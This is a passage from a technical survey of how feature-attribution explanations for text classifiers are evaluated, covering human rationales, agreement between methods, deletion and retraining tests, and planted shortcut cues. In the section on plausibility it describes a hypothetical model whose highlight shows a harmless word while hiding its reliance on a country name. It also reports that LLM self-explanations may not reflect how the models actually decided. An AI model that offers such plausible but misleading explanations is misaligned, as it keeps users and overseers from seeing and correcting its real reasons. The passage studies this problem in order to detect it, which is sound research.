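Which system looks better can also depend on the measure. DeYoung and colleagues tested a system in which a selector picks words from the text and a predictor gives a verdict from those words alone. They trained one version on human rationales and another only on the verdicts. On film reviews, the version trained on rationales had a lower word-level F1 (0.285 against 0.322). It did much better (0.124 against 0.012) on a measure that compares whole passages, where a selected passage matches a marked one only if their overlap is more than half of the text they cover together. Training on human rationales seems to have taught the selector to pick connected phrases, as people do, but not to find more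 of the right words.

### Whose reasons count

People who agree on a label can disagree on the reasons. Jakobsen and colleagues give the example of a question about where to find people standing in a line outside. Two people may both choose "bus depot", one because of "people standing" and the other because of "a line outside".

The researchers recruited people who were Black, Latino or White, and either under 36 or over 37, to find out whether such differences are related to social group. After exclusions, 744 people remained in the six groups. One person from each group marked each of 1,243 sentences or questions, taken from two sentiment datasets and one set of common-sense questions. All six people chose the same label for only 522 items (42%), and the researchers compared rationales just for these.

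White annotators' rationales were on average the most similar to those of other groups. On the sentiment datasets, young Black annotators' rationales differed the most from those of other groups. But no two people from the same group marked the same sentence, so the study can't show whether people differ more between groups than within them.

Jakobsen and colleagues then compared the rationales with saliency scores for 16 models. For sentiment, the scores matched older annotators better than younger ones in every ethnic group, except for White annotators on one of the two datasets. The average F1 was 0.29, and the gap between a model's best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054. The researchers conclude that models that are equally accurate for everyone may still be right for reasons that only some groups share.

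Part of this result may come from how many words people marked. For each group, the researchers selected as many of a model's top words as the group marked on average. Marking more words raises the F1 expected by chance, from about 0.25 when a map and a person each pick a quarter of the words at random to about 0.33 when each picks a third. On the dataset of film-review sentences, young Black annotators marked 25.1% of the words and older ones 32.1%. In all six comparisons between younger and older annotators on the sentiment datasets, the group that marked more words also matched the models better, including in the exception, where young White annotators marked more than older ones.

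The average of 0.29 is close to what the same number of randomly chosen words would score. A measure such as kappa would have corrected for this chance agreement. But the length of the rationales does not explain all the differences in agreement. On the other sentiment dataset, young Black annotators marked slightly more words than average and still agreed least with the other groups.

Larger models were generally more accurate than smaller ones, but their saliency scores matched human rationales less well in most comparisons. The larger models may rely on words that people would not choose, or the explanation methods may work less well on them, and we cannot distinguish these possibilities by comparing scores with human rationales.

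### Rationales from large language models

A large language model can produce its own rationale when asked which words support its answer. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) compared such self-explanations with human marks. The revised version covers Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Brandl and Eberle used kappa instead of F1 because F1 does not correct for chance agreement and tends to be higher when people mark closer to half of the words.

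On English film reviews, kappa between model and human was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. On news articles about forced labour, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.48, depending on the model and the type of abuse. Agreement was lowest for "abuse of vulnerability", which has few typical keywords, and higher for excessive overtime, where words such as "hours" and "day" make the abuse easy to identify. On claims about climate change, kappa was between 0.12 and 0.24.

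The climate result is less poor than it looks, because a model can't be expected to match human reasons much better than people match each other's. The three human annotators reached an average kappa of only 0.36 among themselves. One of the claims was that the polar bear population has been growing, with no place or starting date given, so people could reasonably disagree about which facts were relevant.

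Brandl and Eberle also masked words and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. Masking the words the model had chosen lowered it at least as fast as masking the words people had chosen, especially over the first tenth of the text to be masked. Masking the words ranked highest by layer-wise relevance propagation, a saliency method that passes the output back through the network, generally had a weaker effect. This method often gave its highest scores to a technical marker at the start of the text or, in the news articles, to words such as "Reuters" and "CNN".

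On this evidence, plausible rationales need not be less faithful than implausible ones, but the comparison favoured the self-explanations. Brandl and Eberle masked the words in the human rationales and self-explanations in order of how much masking each word changed the output, starting with the largest change. For the saliency method, they used the method's own ranking. When they masked the self-explanations in random order, the effect was weaker.

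The study also asked models for reasons only when their answer was correct. A person who disputes a wrong verdict needs to know the reasons for it, and a rationale for the right label is not a useful standard for judging those reasons. A plausible self-explanation is also weak evidence of what produced the answer. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* argues that such an explanation shows that the model can generate a rationale, but not that it has identified the source of the decision.

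### The dispute over plausibility

The main argument against plausibility is that explanations can score higher by hiding a model's bad reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) illustrate this in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The model that classifies it consists of a selector and a predictor, like the system in ERASER. The selector has learned from its training data that "Iran" goes with negative reviews more reliably than "disappointed" does, since people also write "not disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the verdict from negative to positive.

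However, the developers have also trained the selector to imitate human rationales, and people avoid giving the name of a country as a reason for disliking a film. So the selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes only "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor has learned that the selector sends this word only for negative reviews, so it outputs "negative". The highlight would match a human rationale perfectly, so a user would think the model had made an innocent mistake about one word and would never learn how it uses the names of countries.

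The highlight meets a common standard of faithfulness, because "disappointed" was the only word the predictor received. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the problem to social attribution, their term for readers assigning a highlight a purpose as well as a cause. Readers may take a highlight as a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything that mattered, or they may take it as evidence, chosen afterwards to support the decision. A reader who takes "disappointed" as a summary will conclude that "Iran" played no part.

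Human rationales usually mark evidence for a label, since annotators know the label before they mark any words. Saliency scores are instead meant to show how much each word influenced the model's output. If a designer adjusts a heat map to resemble a human rationale, readers may mistake a justification of the output for an account of how the model produced it.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose making the purpose explicit. The model first gives a verdict on the full text, then a selector picks some words, and a final check confirms that the model gives the same verdict on those words alone. This guarantees that the highlighted words support the verdict. But it doesn't guarantee that "Iran" will be highlighted, because "disappointed" alone passes the check if the model also gives a negative verdict on it.

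Neely and colleagues give the opposite advice. After finding that explanation methods mostly disagree about how to rank words by importance, they doubt that a single ideal ranking exists. They recommend trying several methods and having people check which explanations "align with human intuition for the particular use case at hand". They also want explanations to be faithful to the model, and suggest combining the human check with other tests.

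Their advice goes wrong on a model that relies on a spurious word. Suppose the employee who sorts reviews tries two methods on the full-stop model. The first colours the full stop, and the second colours "Great" and "thanks". Going by intuition, the employee will keep the second method and discard the first, which reveals the fault. That choice would be right for a model that relies on "Great" and "thanks", but the employee does not know which kind of model this is. Experts may not do better. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which experts tended to trust explanations too much.

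Intuition is more useful once there is independent evidence that the method is faithful, because a clash between the map and people's expectations then suggests a problem with the model. Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier, which relied on the word "Posting", is an example. Jacovi and Goldberg also accept this use, and describe a user who trusts a model less because its highlights fall on punctuation. They object to choosing or training explanations to be convincing. Neely and colleagues' recommendation is defensible as a way to examine a model, but not as a way to choose between explanation methods.

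Another practical argument for plausibility is that people may ignore an explanation they can't accept. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves note that an incomprehensible highlight can make a user lose trust in a model even when its decision was reasonable. Users would be right to lose trust in the full-stop model, but they may distrust the map instead, like the participant who marked down a red full stop. Moving the colour to "Great" would make the map easier to accept, but it would remove the warning that the model relies on the full stop. It would be better to show how the verdict changes without the full stop, which is harder for a reader to dismiss.

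The practical argument is stronger when the odd-looking words carry no information about the text. Most readers of a news article would not benefit from seeing a technical marker in deep red, and a designer could reasonably leave it uncoloured and tell readers so. But a model that judges forced labour by the name of a news agency has the same kind of fault as one that judges reviews by their full stops, and a rule that removed every word people find implausible would hide that fault by removing "Reuters".

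## Agreement between explanation methods

Researchers can also judge an explanation method without human rationales, by comparing its scores with those of other methods on the same text. Under this approach, a new method is suspect if it ranks the words of a review quite differently from several established methods that largely agree with each other. Neely and colleagues call this practice "agreement as evaluation" and argue that researchers should give it up. They trace it to Jain and Wallace, who used it in 2019 to criticize attention as an explanation.

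### Kendall's tau

LIME's scores are regression weights, while those of Integrated Gradients add up to a difference in the model's output, so it makes little sense to compare the numbers directly. Researchers usually compare the rankings. Kendall's tau takes every pair of words and checks whether two rankings put them in the same order. For $n$ words without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

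Identical rankings get 1, exactly reversed rankings get −1, and unrelated rankings get 0 on average.

Suppose that two methods rank the four words of Don's review, leaving out the punctuation. Method A ranks them "Great", "thanks", "service", "Don", and method B ranks them "Great", "Don", "service", "thanks". Both methods put "Great" above the other three words, so they agree on three of the six pairs of words. They rank the other three words in opposite orders, so they disagree on the remaining three pairs, and tau is $(3-3)/6 = 0$. Two unrelated rankings would also have a tau of 0 on average, even though these two methods chose the same top word.

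Tau is easier to interpret as the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way, which is $(1+\tau)/2$. A tau of 0.65 means that they agree on about 83% of pairs, and a tau of 0.11 means that they agree on about 55%. Random rankings would agree on about 50%.

### The case against attention

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights show what a model relied on, they should correlate with other measures of importance. They compared the weights with the gradient for each word and with leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time and records how much the output changes. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. Across twelve tasks, the average Kendall's tau between its attention weights and the other measures ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out.

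Gradients and leave-one-out correlated better with each other than either did with attention, typically by more than 0.2, which makes attention's low correlations more damaging. The one exception was a dataset of sentence pairs. Jain and Wallace also replaced the recurrent part of the network, a BiLSTM, with a layer that handles each word separately, and the correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect that the correlation was lower with the BiLSTM because its hidden states mix information from different words. They concede that neither gradients nor leave-one-out is a ground truth, and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective.

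In *Attention is not not Explanation*, the best-known reply to Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) find the correlation results convincing but object to the argument based on constructing different attention weights that produce the same output. They argue that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights inserted by hand, separately for each text, do not belong to any model that could have produced them. They also argue that attention provides one possible explanation rather than the only one, so an alternative does not make the original false.

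Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In the simplest, they gave every word equal attention weight and retrained the model. This made almost no difference on two news datasets (F1 fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other), so attention weights can't explain much on those datasets. One of them is the newsgroup dataset on which Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations. Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the model from different random starting points to see how much attention weights normally vary.

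They also tested the BiLSTM's attention weights by fixing them in a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On IMDb film reviews, this network reached an F1 of 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the BiLSTM's weights. The BiLSTM's weights clearly contain information about which words matter for the task, although their correlation with the gradients was only 0.37. However, their usefulness to another network doesn't establish that they show what the BiLSTM relied on.

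Wiegreffe and Pinter's last test was a fairer version of the search for alternative attention weights. They trained a whole new network to copy the original's outputs while attending to different words. This worked, but the new weights differed less from the original's than those Jain and Wallace had constructed, and the simpler network performed poorly on IMDb using the new weights (0.700). *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training did not produce different attention weights for question answering or sentence-pair tasks.

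Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that an explanation need not be the only one also weakens the correlation test, though they do not use it that way. If several rankings can be legitimate, attention may differ from gradients without being wrong. Other researchers still adopted the test and began to present higher correlations as progress. One example, mentioned by Neely and colleagues, is the work of Mohankumar and colleagues, who modified a BiLSTM so that its attention weights correlated better with Integrated Gradients.

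### Six explanations of the same prediction

Neely and colleagues measured how well the established methods agree with one another. They compared attention with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP, Grad-SHAP (which builds on Integrated Gradients) and Deep-SHAP (which builds on DeepLIFT). They used five datasets. IMDb consists of film reviews, and SST-2 of single sentences from film reviews. In MNLI and SNLI, the model predicts whether one sentence implies another, and in Quora, whether two questions are duplicates.

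They used DistilBERT, a smaller version of the transformer BERT, and the same kind of BiLSTM as Jain and Wallace. They trained three copies of each model on each dataset and explained 500 test texts per copy. For DistilBERT, they merged the attention weights of all layers with attention rollout, which assumes each layer mixes the words in proportion to those weights.

The table shows the average tau for selected pairs of methods on one dataset of each type.

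| Methods compared | IMDb, BiLSTM | IMDb, DistilBERT | SNLI, BiLSTM | SNLI, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
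| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

On the BiLSTM with film reviews, attention correlates poorly with the other methods, which correlate well with one another. On DistilBERT, almost all pairs of methods correlate poorly. Attention's correlations with the other methods range from 0.05 to 0.27 across the five datasets, and only the two pairs of methods that share most of their calculation correlate moderately.

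An earlier version of the work, *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), gives averages that leave out those two related pairs. Between methods other than attention, the average tau was 0.43 on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. Between attention and the other methods, it was 0.18 on the BiLSTM and 0.17 on DistilBERT. On DistilBERT, attention therefore agreed with the other methods more than they agreed with each other. It also ranks first there among all six methods by average agreement with the rest, leaving out the related pairs, so the test that discredited attention on the BiLSTM would make it the best explanation on DistilBERT.

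Agreement also varies a lot between texts. On SST-2 with DistilBERT, tau between attention and Integrated Gradients averaged 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.17. Tau between unrelated rankings of 19 words, the average length of these sentences, would have almost exactly the same standard deviation.

Attention agrees poorly with other explanation methods, and not only in models that barely need their attention weights. When Neely and colleagues made the weights equal, the BiLSTM's accuracy hardly changed, but DistilBERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 78% to 60%. DistilBERT therefore relied heavily on its attention weights for MNLI, yet their correlation with the other methods was still only between 0.19 and 0.27.

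### Whether a method has failed

Neely and colleagues first argue that attention can't be expected to correlate with the other methods when those methods don't correlate with one another. A defender of the agreement test could reply that most of the methods must therefore be bad.

That reply is valid if there is one correct ranking of the words. Whenever LIME and Integrated Gradients put two words in opposite orders, at least one of the methods is wrong about that pair. On IMDb with DistilBERT, they disagree on about 45% of pairs, so one of them must be wrong on at least 22% of all pairs. That method's tau with the correct ranking is then at most about 0.55. Neely and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2021 version, writing that anyone who accepted the test would have to conclude that at most one of the methods is close to the ideal. They take this as a reason to doubt the test.

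Even then, low agreement would not show which method is wrong. If two methods mark "Great" and "thanks" in Don's review and a third marks the full stop, the third looks wrong, although it is the only faithful one. Something like this may happen in practice, since Neely and colleagues cite a finding by Camburu and colleagues that LIME and SHAP both tend to give the highest score to a word that contributed nothing.

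High agreement is just as hard to interpret, because there are ways to get it without improving any explanation. Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP agree because they perform similar calculations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control how much explanation methods disagree when they train a model. Agreement then rises because the model has changed, though the explanation methods have not. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that an explanation will help anyone. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022), Akula and Zhu studied only tasks where attention correlates well with other importance measures. They concluded from experiments with people that attention was still not an effective way to increase trust and reliance.

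### Noise among unimportant words

The second argument is that similar explanations can have poorly correlated rankings. Neely and colleagues show six heat maps that explain the same DistilBERT prediction for one SST-2 sentence. The maps look roughly alike, and all but the Integrated Gradients map highlight the word "technically". Yet the average tau between the methods is 0.01.

Tau gives every pair of words the same weight. In a long text, most pairs consist of two words that hardly matter, and their order may be close to random. If two methods agree exactly on the top $m$ of $n$ words and are unrelated on the rest, the expected tau is

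$$\tau = 1 - \frac{(n-m)(n-m-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For a 180-word review and a shared top ten, this gives a tau of 0.11, the same as the value for LIME and Integrated Gradients on IMDb with DistilBERT. That value could therefore reflect either complete agreement on every word a reader would notice in the heat map or slight agreement throughout the ranking.

Jain and Wallace had already answered this objection by arguing that noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, which was higher. The same reply applies here, because LIME and Integrated Gradients reached 0.65 on the BiLSTM with the same reviews. Noise could explain the difference between the models only if the order of the unimportant words is much less stable for DistilBERT. That is possible, but showing it requires looking at the top words separately.

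A different correlation measure may not help. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) compared attention with importance scores for 10,000 images. For most images, tau was about 0.05, while cosine similarity, which compares the scores themselves, was above 0.7. The higher figure is weak evidence of agreement, because two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

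Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they count as disagreement. Most said that they look at the five to ten most important features, which for a text are words. Almost all (24) said that the scores of different methods can't be compared directly. The researchers turned the answers into six measures:

- **Feature agreement** is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common.
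- **Rank agreement** also requires a shared feature to have the same position in both rankings.
- **Sign agreement** requires it to count in the same direction, for or against the prediction.
- **Signed rank agreement** requires the same position and the same direction.
- **Rank correlation** compares the order of a chosen set of features, using Spearman's coefficient, a relative of tau.
- **Pairwise rank agreement** is the share of pairs from such a set that have the same order in both rankings.

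The first four measures depend on $k$. For the two rankings of Don's four words, feature agreement is 1 when $k = 1$, because both rank "Great" first. It falls to 1/2 when $k = 2$, rises to 2/3 when $k = 3$ and returns to 1 when $k = 4$, because both lists then contain every word. *PLEX* (2025), which proposes a new explanation method for classifiers built on large language models, reports the same pattern. The method's top word matched LIME's nearly 80% of the time, and the overlap fell to 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three, then rose steadily. Any two rankings will overlap more as $k$ approaches the length of the sentence, although *PLEX* treats the rise as a sign that the methods converge on the important words.

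Krishna and colleagues tested six methods on a recurrent network that sorts news texts by topic, with $k = 11$, a quarter of the average text length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but this measure is very strict. If one method adds a single word at the top and otherwise keeps the other method's order, the two share ten of their eleven top words but have a rank agreement of zero. Feature agreement is easier to interpret. Plain gradients and gradients multiplied by the input, one of the better pairs, scored 0.61, compared with about 0.25 for two random selections. Even these closely related methods disagreed on about four of the eleven top words.

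Some of the disagreement arises because a fixed $k$ doesn't suit every text. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) chooses $k$ separately for each explanation, based on the distribution of its scores. This reduced the disagreement, especially for Integrated Gradients and for gradients multiplied by the input. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) refines this approach by treating a run of neighbouring high-scoring words as one signal and keeping only the word with the highest score. For example, if one method puts most of the importance on "New" and another on "York", they may be pointing to the same phrase.

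Noise at the bottom of the ranking therefore accounts for some of the low tau values, and tau on a long text is a poor measure of whether two heat maps look alike. But the methods also disagree about the top words, which this noise cannot explain.

### Different definitions of importance

Third, Neely and colleagues question whether one ideal ranking exists. A ranking of words captures only a small part of what a model does, so several rankings may be equally faithful. In one of their examples, the task is to decide whether "But there are many more who still need our help" implies "10,000 people still need our help". The methods highlight different words, with an average tau of 0.05, and it isn't obvious which ranking is right.

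Several methods also give different but equally correct scores for the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues on similar grounds that a disagreement is informative only if the methods share certain choices, such as the baseline and the way they alter the input. It recommends checking whether the methods explain the same output and score the same units before drawing any conclusion. It also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can satisfy all of a short list of intuitive properties, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

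Different definitions can also explain why agreement depends on the model. If a model's output is just a weighted sum of its inputs, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values with a baseline of zero all give each input the same score, its weight times its value. The methods give different scores when inputs interact, as they do in $\min$. The BiLSTM may treat a film review more like a sum of good and bad words than DistilBERT does. Deciding whether one sentence implies another requires comparing words, and on that task the methods disagree on the BiLSTM too. Krishna and colleagues likewise suggest that disagreement increases with model complexity. On two datasets without text, they found at least as much disagreement for a neural network as for logistic regression.

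This is the most convincing of the three arguments, but it does not apply to every pair. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both supposed to approximate the same Shapley values. Their tau was 0.70 on IMDb with the BiLSTM, but between 0.04 and 0.18 across the five datasets with DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues call this surprising and warn that the two methods are not interchangeable. If both methods aim at the same quantity and produce nearly unrelated rankings, at least one of them is a poor approximation for this model. Low agreement is a useful warning here because the methods share a definition, though it doesn't show which approximation is poor.

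A correlation between two methods is easier to judge when we also know how well one method's rankings agree across slightly different models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) made ten copies of DistilBERT, each with small random changes to its attention weights, and ranked the words of test sentences by attention in each copy. The average Spearman correlation between copies was 0.64, which typically corresponds to a tau of about 0.45. A correlation of 1 therefore shouldn't be expected when models differ even slightly. However, this benchmark depends on the size of the changes, and the order of neighbouring words was much more stable when the copies differed only through fine-tuning. Differences between models also can't explain why two methods disagree about the same model.

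### Large language models

Measurements on current large language models are scattered and hard to compare with Neely and colleagues' results, partly because these models generate their answers piece by piece. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that gradient methods have to compute scores across all these steps, that noise can accumulate, and that the resulting scores can be distributed very differently between methods.

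*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used saliency scores to check whether a model's written explanations are consistent with its answers. For 10,880 common-sense questions, it ranked the same sets of explanations with LIME and with a version of Integrated Gradients. The rankings agreed only moderately, and the two methods put the same explanation first about 20% of the time. Training a model to be more consistent according to LIME did not improve its consistency as measured by Integrated Gradients.

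Agreement can be higher for units other than words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 features inside a language model instead of the words in its input. Two gradient-based methods correlated strongly with each other and moderately with SHAP. None of the three correlated with the weights of a classifier trained on the same features, although those weights could also have been used as importance scores. Krishna and colleagues had found that agreement on images also varied with the unit. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

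A language model's explanations of its own decision can also conflict. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) had models decide whether two records describe the same thing, then explain the decision in two ways, by scoring the features and by changing some of them to reverse the decision. ChatGPT-5 and especially Llama-3.1 often changed features other than the ones they had scored highest. Claude-4.6 was more consistent. The models wrote these explanations themselves, whereas saliency scores are computed from a model. Even when a model's two explanations are consistent, both could be wrong.

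### How practitioners choose

Disagreement between methods is a common problem for people who use explanations at work. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

In a separate study, the researchers showed 25 people pairs of explanations for a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose one explanation or answer that it depends. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradients multiplied by the input in 7.0%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date rather than the explanations on the screen. For another third, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition better. Neely and colleagues recommended this criterion in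 2022, but had recommended diagnostic tests instead in the 2021 version.

Fourteen of the participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had personal criteria for choosing a method, such as how easy it is to use or how recent its paper is. Five had no way to decide. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

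## Tests that alter the input or the model

Researchers can also check an explanation against the model itself, without human rationales or a second explanation method. If the model relied on the words a heat map marks, deleting them should change the output. Researchers can also train a model to rely on a cue they have chosen and see whether the heat map marks it. Both tests are automatic, but they sometimes favour different explanation methods, as do different versions of the deletion test.

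### Deleting or keeping the marked words

ERASER, the benchmark with the human rationales, also has two scores for faithfulness. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the words with the highest saliency scores. DeYoung and colleagues define

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

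where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the marked words. Comprehensiveness is how far the probability falls when the marked words go, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is how far it falls when *only* the marked words stay, so, confusingly, a low value is good.

The next table gives invented probabilities for the model that relies on Don's full stop.

| Text given to the model | Probability of "positive" |
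|---|---|
| Great service, thanks Don. | 0.97 |
| The same without the full stop | 0.40 |
| The same without "Great" | 0.94 |
| Only the full stop | 0.88 |
| Only "Great" | 0.38 |

The faithful map ranks the full stop highest. If $r$ contains only the top token, this map's comprehensiveness is $0.97 - 0.40 = 0.57$ and its sufficiency is $0.97 - 0.88 = 0.09$. The unfaithful map ranks "Great" highest, so its comprehensiveness is $0.97 - 0.94 = 0.03$ and its sufficiency is $0.97 - 0.38 = 0.59$. It fails both tests, although it matched the human rationale perfectly.

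There is no fixed number of words to delete, so DeYoung and colleagues average scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. For their film-review classifier, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. LIME also did best on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.093), but attention (0.097) did better than gradients (0.112). On sentence pairs from SNLI, attention was slightly better than random scores on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) and clearly worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487).

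A map can do well on one score and badly on the other because a word may be enough for a verdict without being necessary. If either "Great" or "thanks" is enough for a fully positive verdict, a map that marks only "Great" has a perfect sufficiency of 0. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, which is no better than that of a map that marks an irrelevant word.

### Texts unlike any the model has seen

The main objection to deletion is that it produces texts unlike anything in the training data. Deleting the full stop from "Great service, thanks Don." leaves something a customer might write, but deleting everything else leaves only a full stop. The model still outputs a probability for this input, which may reveal little about how it uses full stops in real reviews. Comparing a method with random deletion helps only if both make the text equally unnatural. A method that tends to mark verbs, for instance,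 could leave stranger sentences than random deletion does.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this objection in its definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict, within some tolerance, the effects of input changes of a kind that appeared in the model's training data. Under this definition, a masking test, which replaces words with a placeholder called a mask token, counts only if the training data included masked texts.

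Another reply is to retrain the model after each deletion. Hooker and colleagues proposed this for images in 2019, and Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text:

1. Train a model and compute saliency scores for every text.
2. Mask the 10% of words with the highest scores in each text.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and compute the scores again.
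4. Mask another 10%, and continue until every word has gone.

In one test, researchers mask the words with the highest saliency scores and train a new model on the masked text each time, so that the masks themselves no longer confuse the model. If the scores are faithful, performance should fall faster than when the researchers mask random words.

Madsen and colleagues added the recalculation of scores in step 3. Take the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If "great" is masked, the next model can learn from "liked" and will do just as well, even if the first scores were faithful. With recalculated scores, "liked" should be masked next. The researchers tested this on an artificial problem with 16 inputs, four of which carried the same useful information. The performance curve was identical to the curve for the correct order of removal when they recalculated the scores, but not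 when they used the original scores throughout.

They summarise each curve as a percentage:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{area between the random curve and the method's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and the floor}}$$

The floor is the model's performance with every word masked. A method scores 0 if it does no better than random masking, and below 0 if it does worse. The table shows results for a BiLSTM and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on three of the eight datasets. The bAbI task consists of artificial stories with questions.

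| Dataset | Attention, BiLSTM | Gradients, BiLSTM | Integrated Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, RoBERTa | Integrated Gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| bAbI, task 3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method is best for every dataset and model. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients is worse than random masking with the BiLSTM but the best method with RoBERTa. It takes about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients. Attention does well on most of the datasets, which are the ones Jain and Wallace used to argue against treating it as an explanation.

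Retraining takes a lot of computation. One curve requires about ten rounds of training, and Madsen and colleagues repeated everything with five random starting points. They consider the test difficult for large language models and infeasible for SHAP, which is too slow to compute for every text.

A more basic problem is that the test is no longer about one particular model. Once the full stops are gone from the review data, the next model will learn from words such as "Great" and may be just as accurate. The map that marked the full stop was right about the original model, but it earns no credit in the first step of the test. Madsen and colleagues accept that they are testing a type of model on a task, but someone who has to explain a model already in use needs to know about that model.

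Masking can also leak the correct label. A faithful method marks "bad" as important in negative reviews, so the test masks the word there but leaves it in positive ones. A model trained on the masked reviews can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review, and its performance may even rise. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

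*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids the repeated training. Developers fine-tune the model once on data that includes masked texts, then run the same masking procedure on it and check that each masked text resembles the training data. This tests one particular model, but only if its developers trained it this way. The result does not carry over to a model with ordinary training, which may rely on different words.

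### Planting a cue

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) starts with a developer who suspects that a sentiment model reacts to people's names. For one film review, plain gradients gave "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, LIME gave it the lowest and Integrated Gradients put it in the middle. The developer cannot tell which is right, because nobody knows what the model relied on.

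The researchers therefore made models for which they did know. They invented tokens that occur nowhere in the original data, inserted them into copies of real texts, and set the label of each copy according to the tokens. These copies made the training data 20% larger. There were three kinds of cue:

- **Single token:** one invented token means "positive" and another means "negative".
- **Token in context:** these tokens determine the label only if a third invented token is also present.
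- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and their order determines the label.

For cues that need two tokens, the researchers also inserted single tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone did not indicate the label.

They then checked that the models had learned the cues. On test texts whose labels depended only on the cue, the models were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data did no better than chance (50%). On the original test texts, learning the cues lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on average.

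The next table shows precision, the share of top-scoring words that are cue tokens, for sentences from film reviews. Precision covers only the top word when the cue is a single token, and the top two words for the other cues.

| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
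| Gradients, average | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradients multiplied by the input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, placeholder baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

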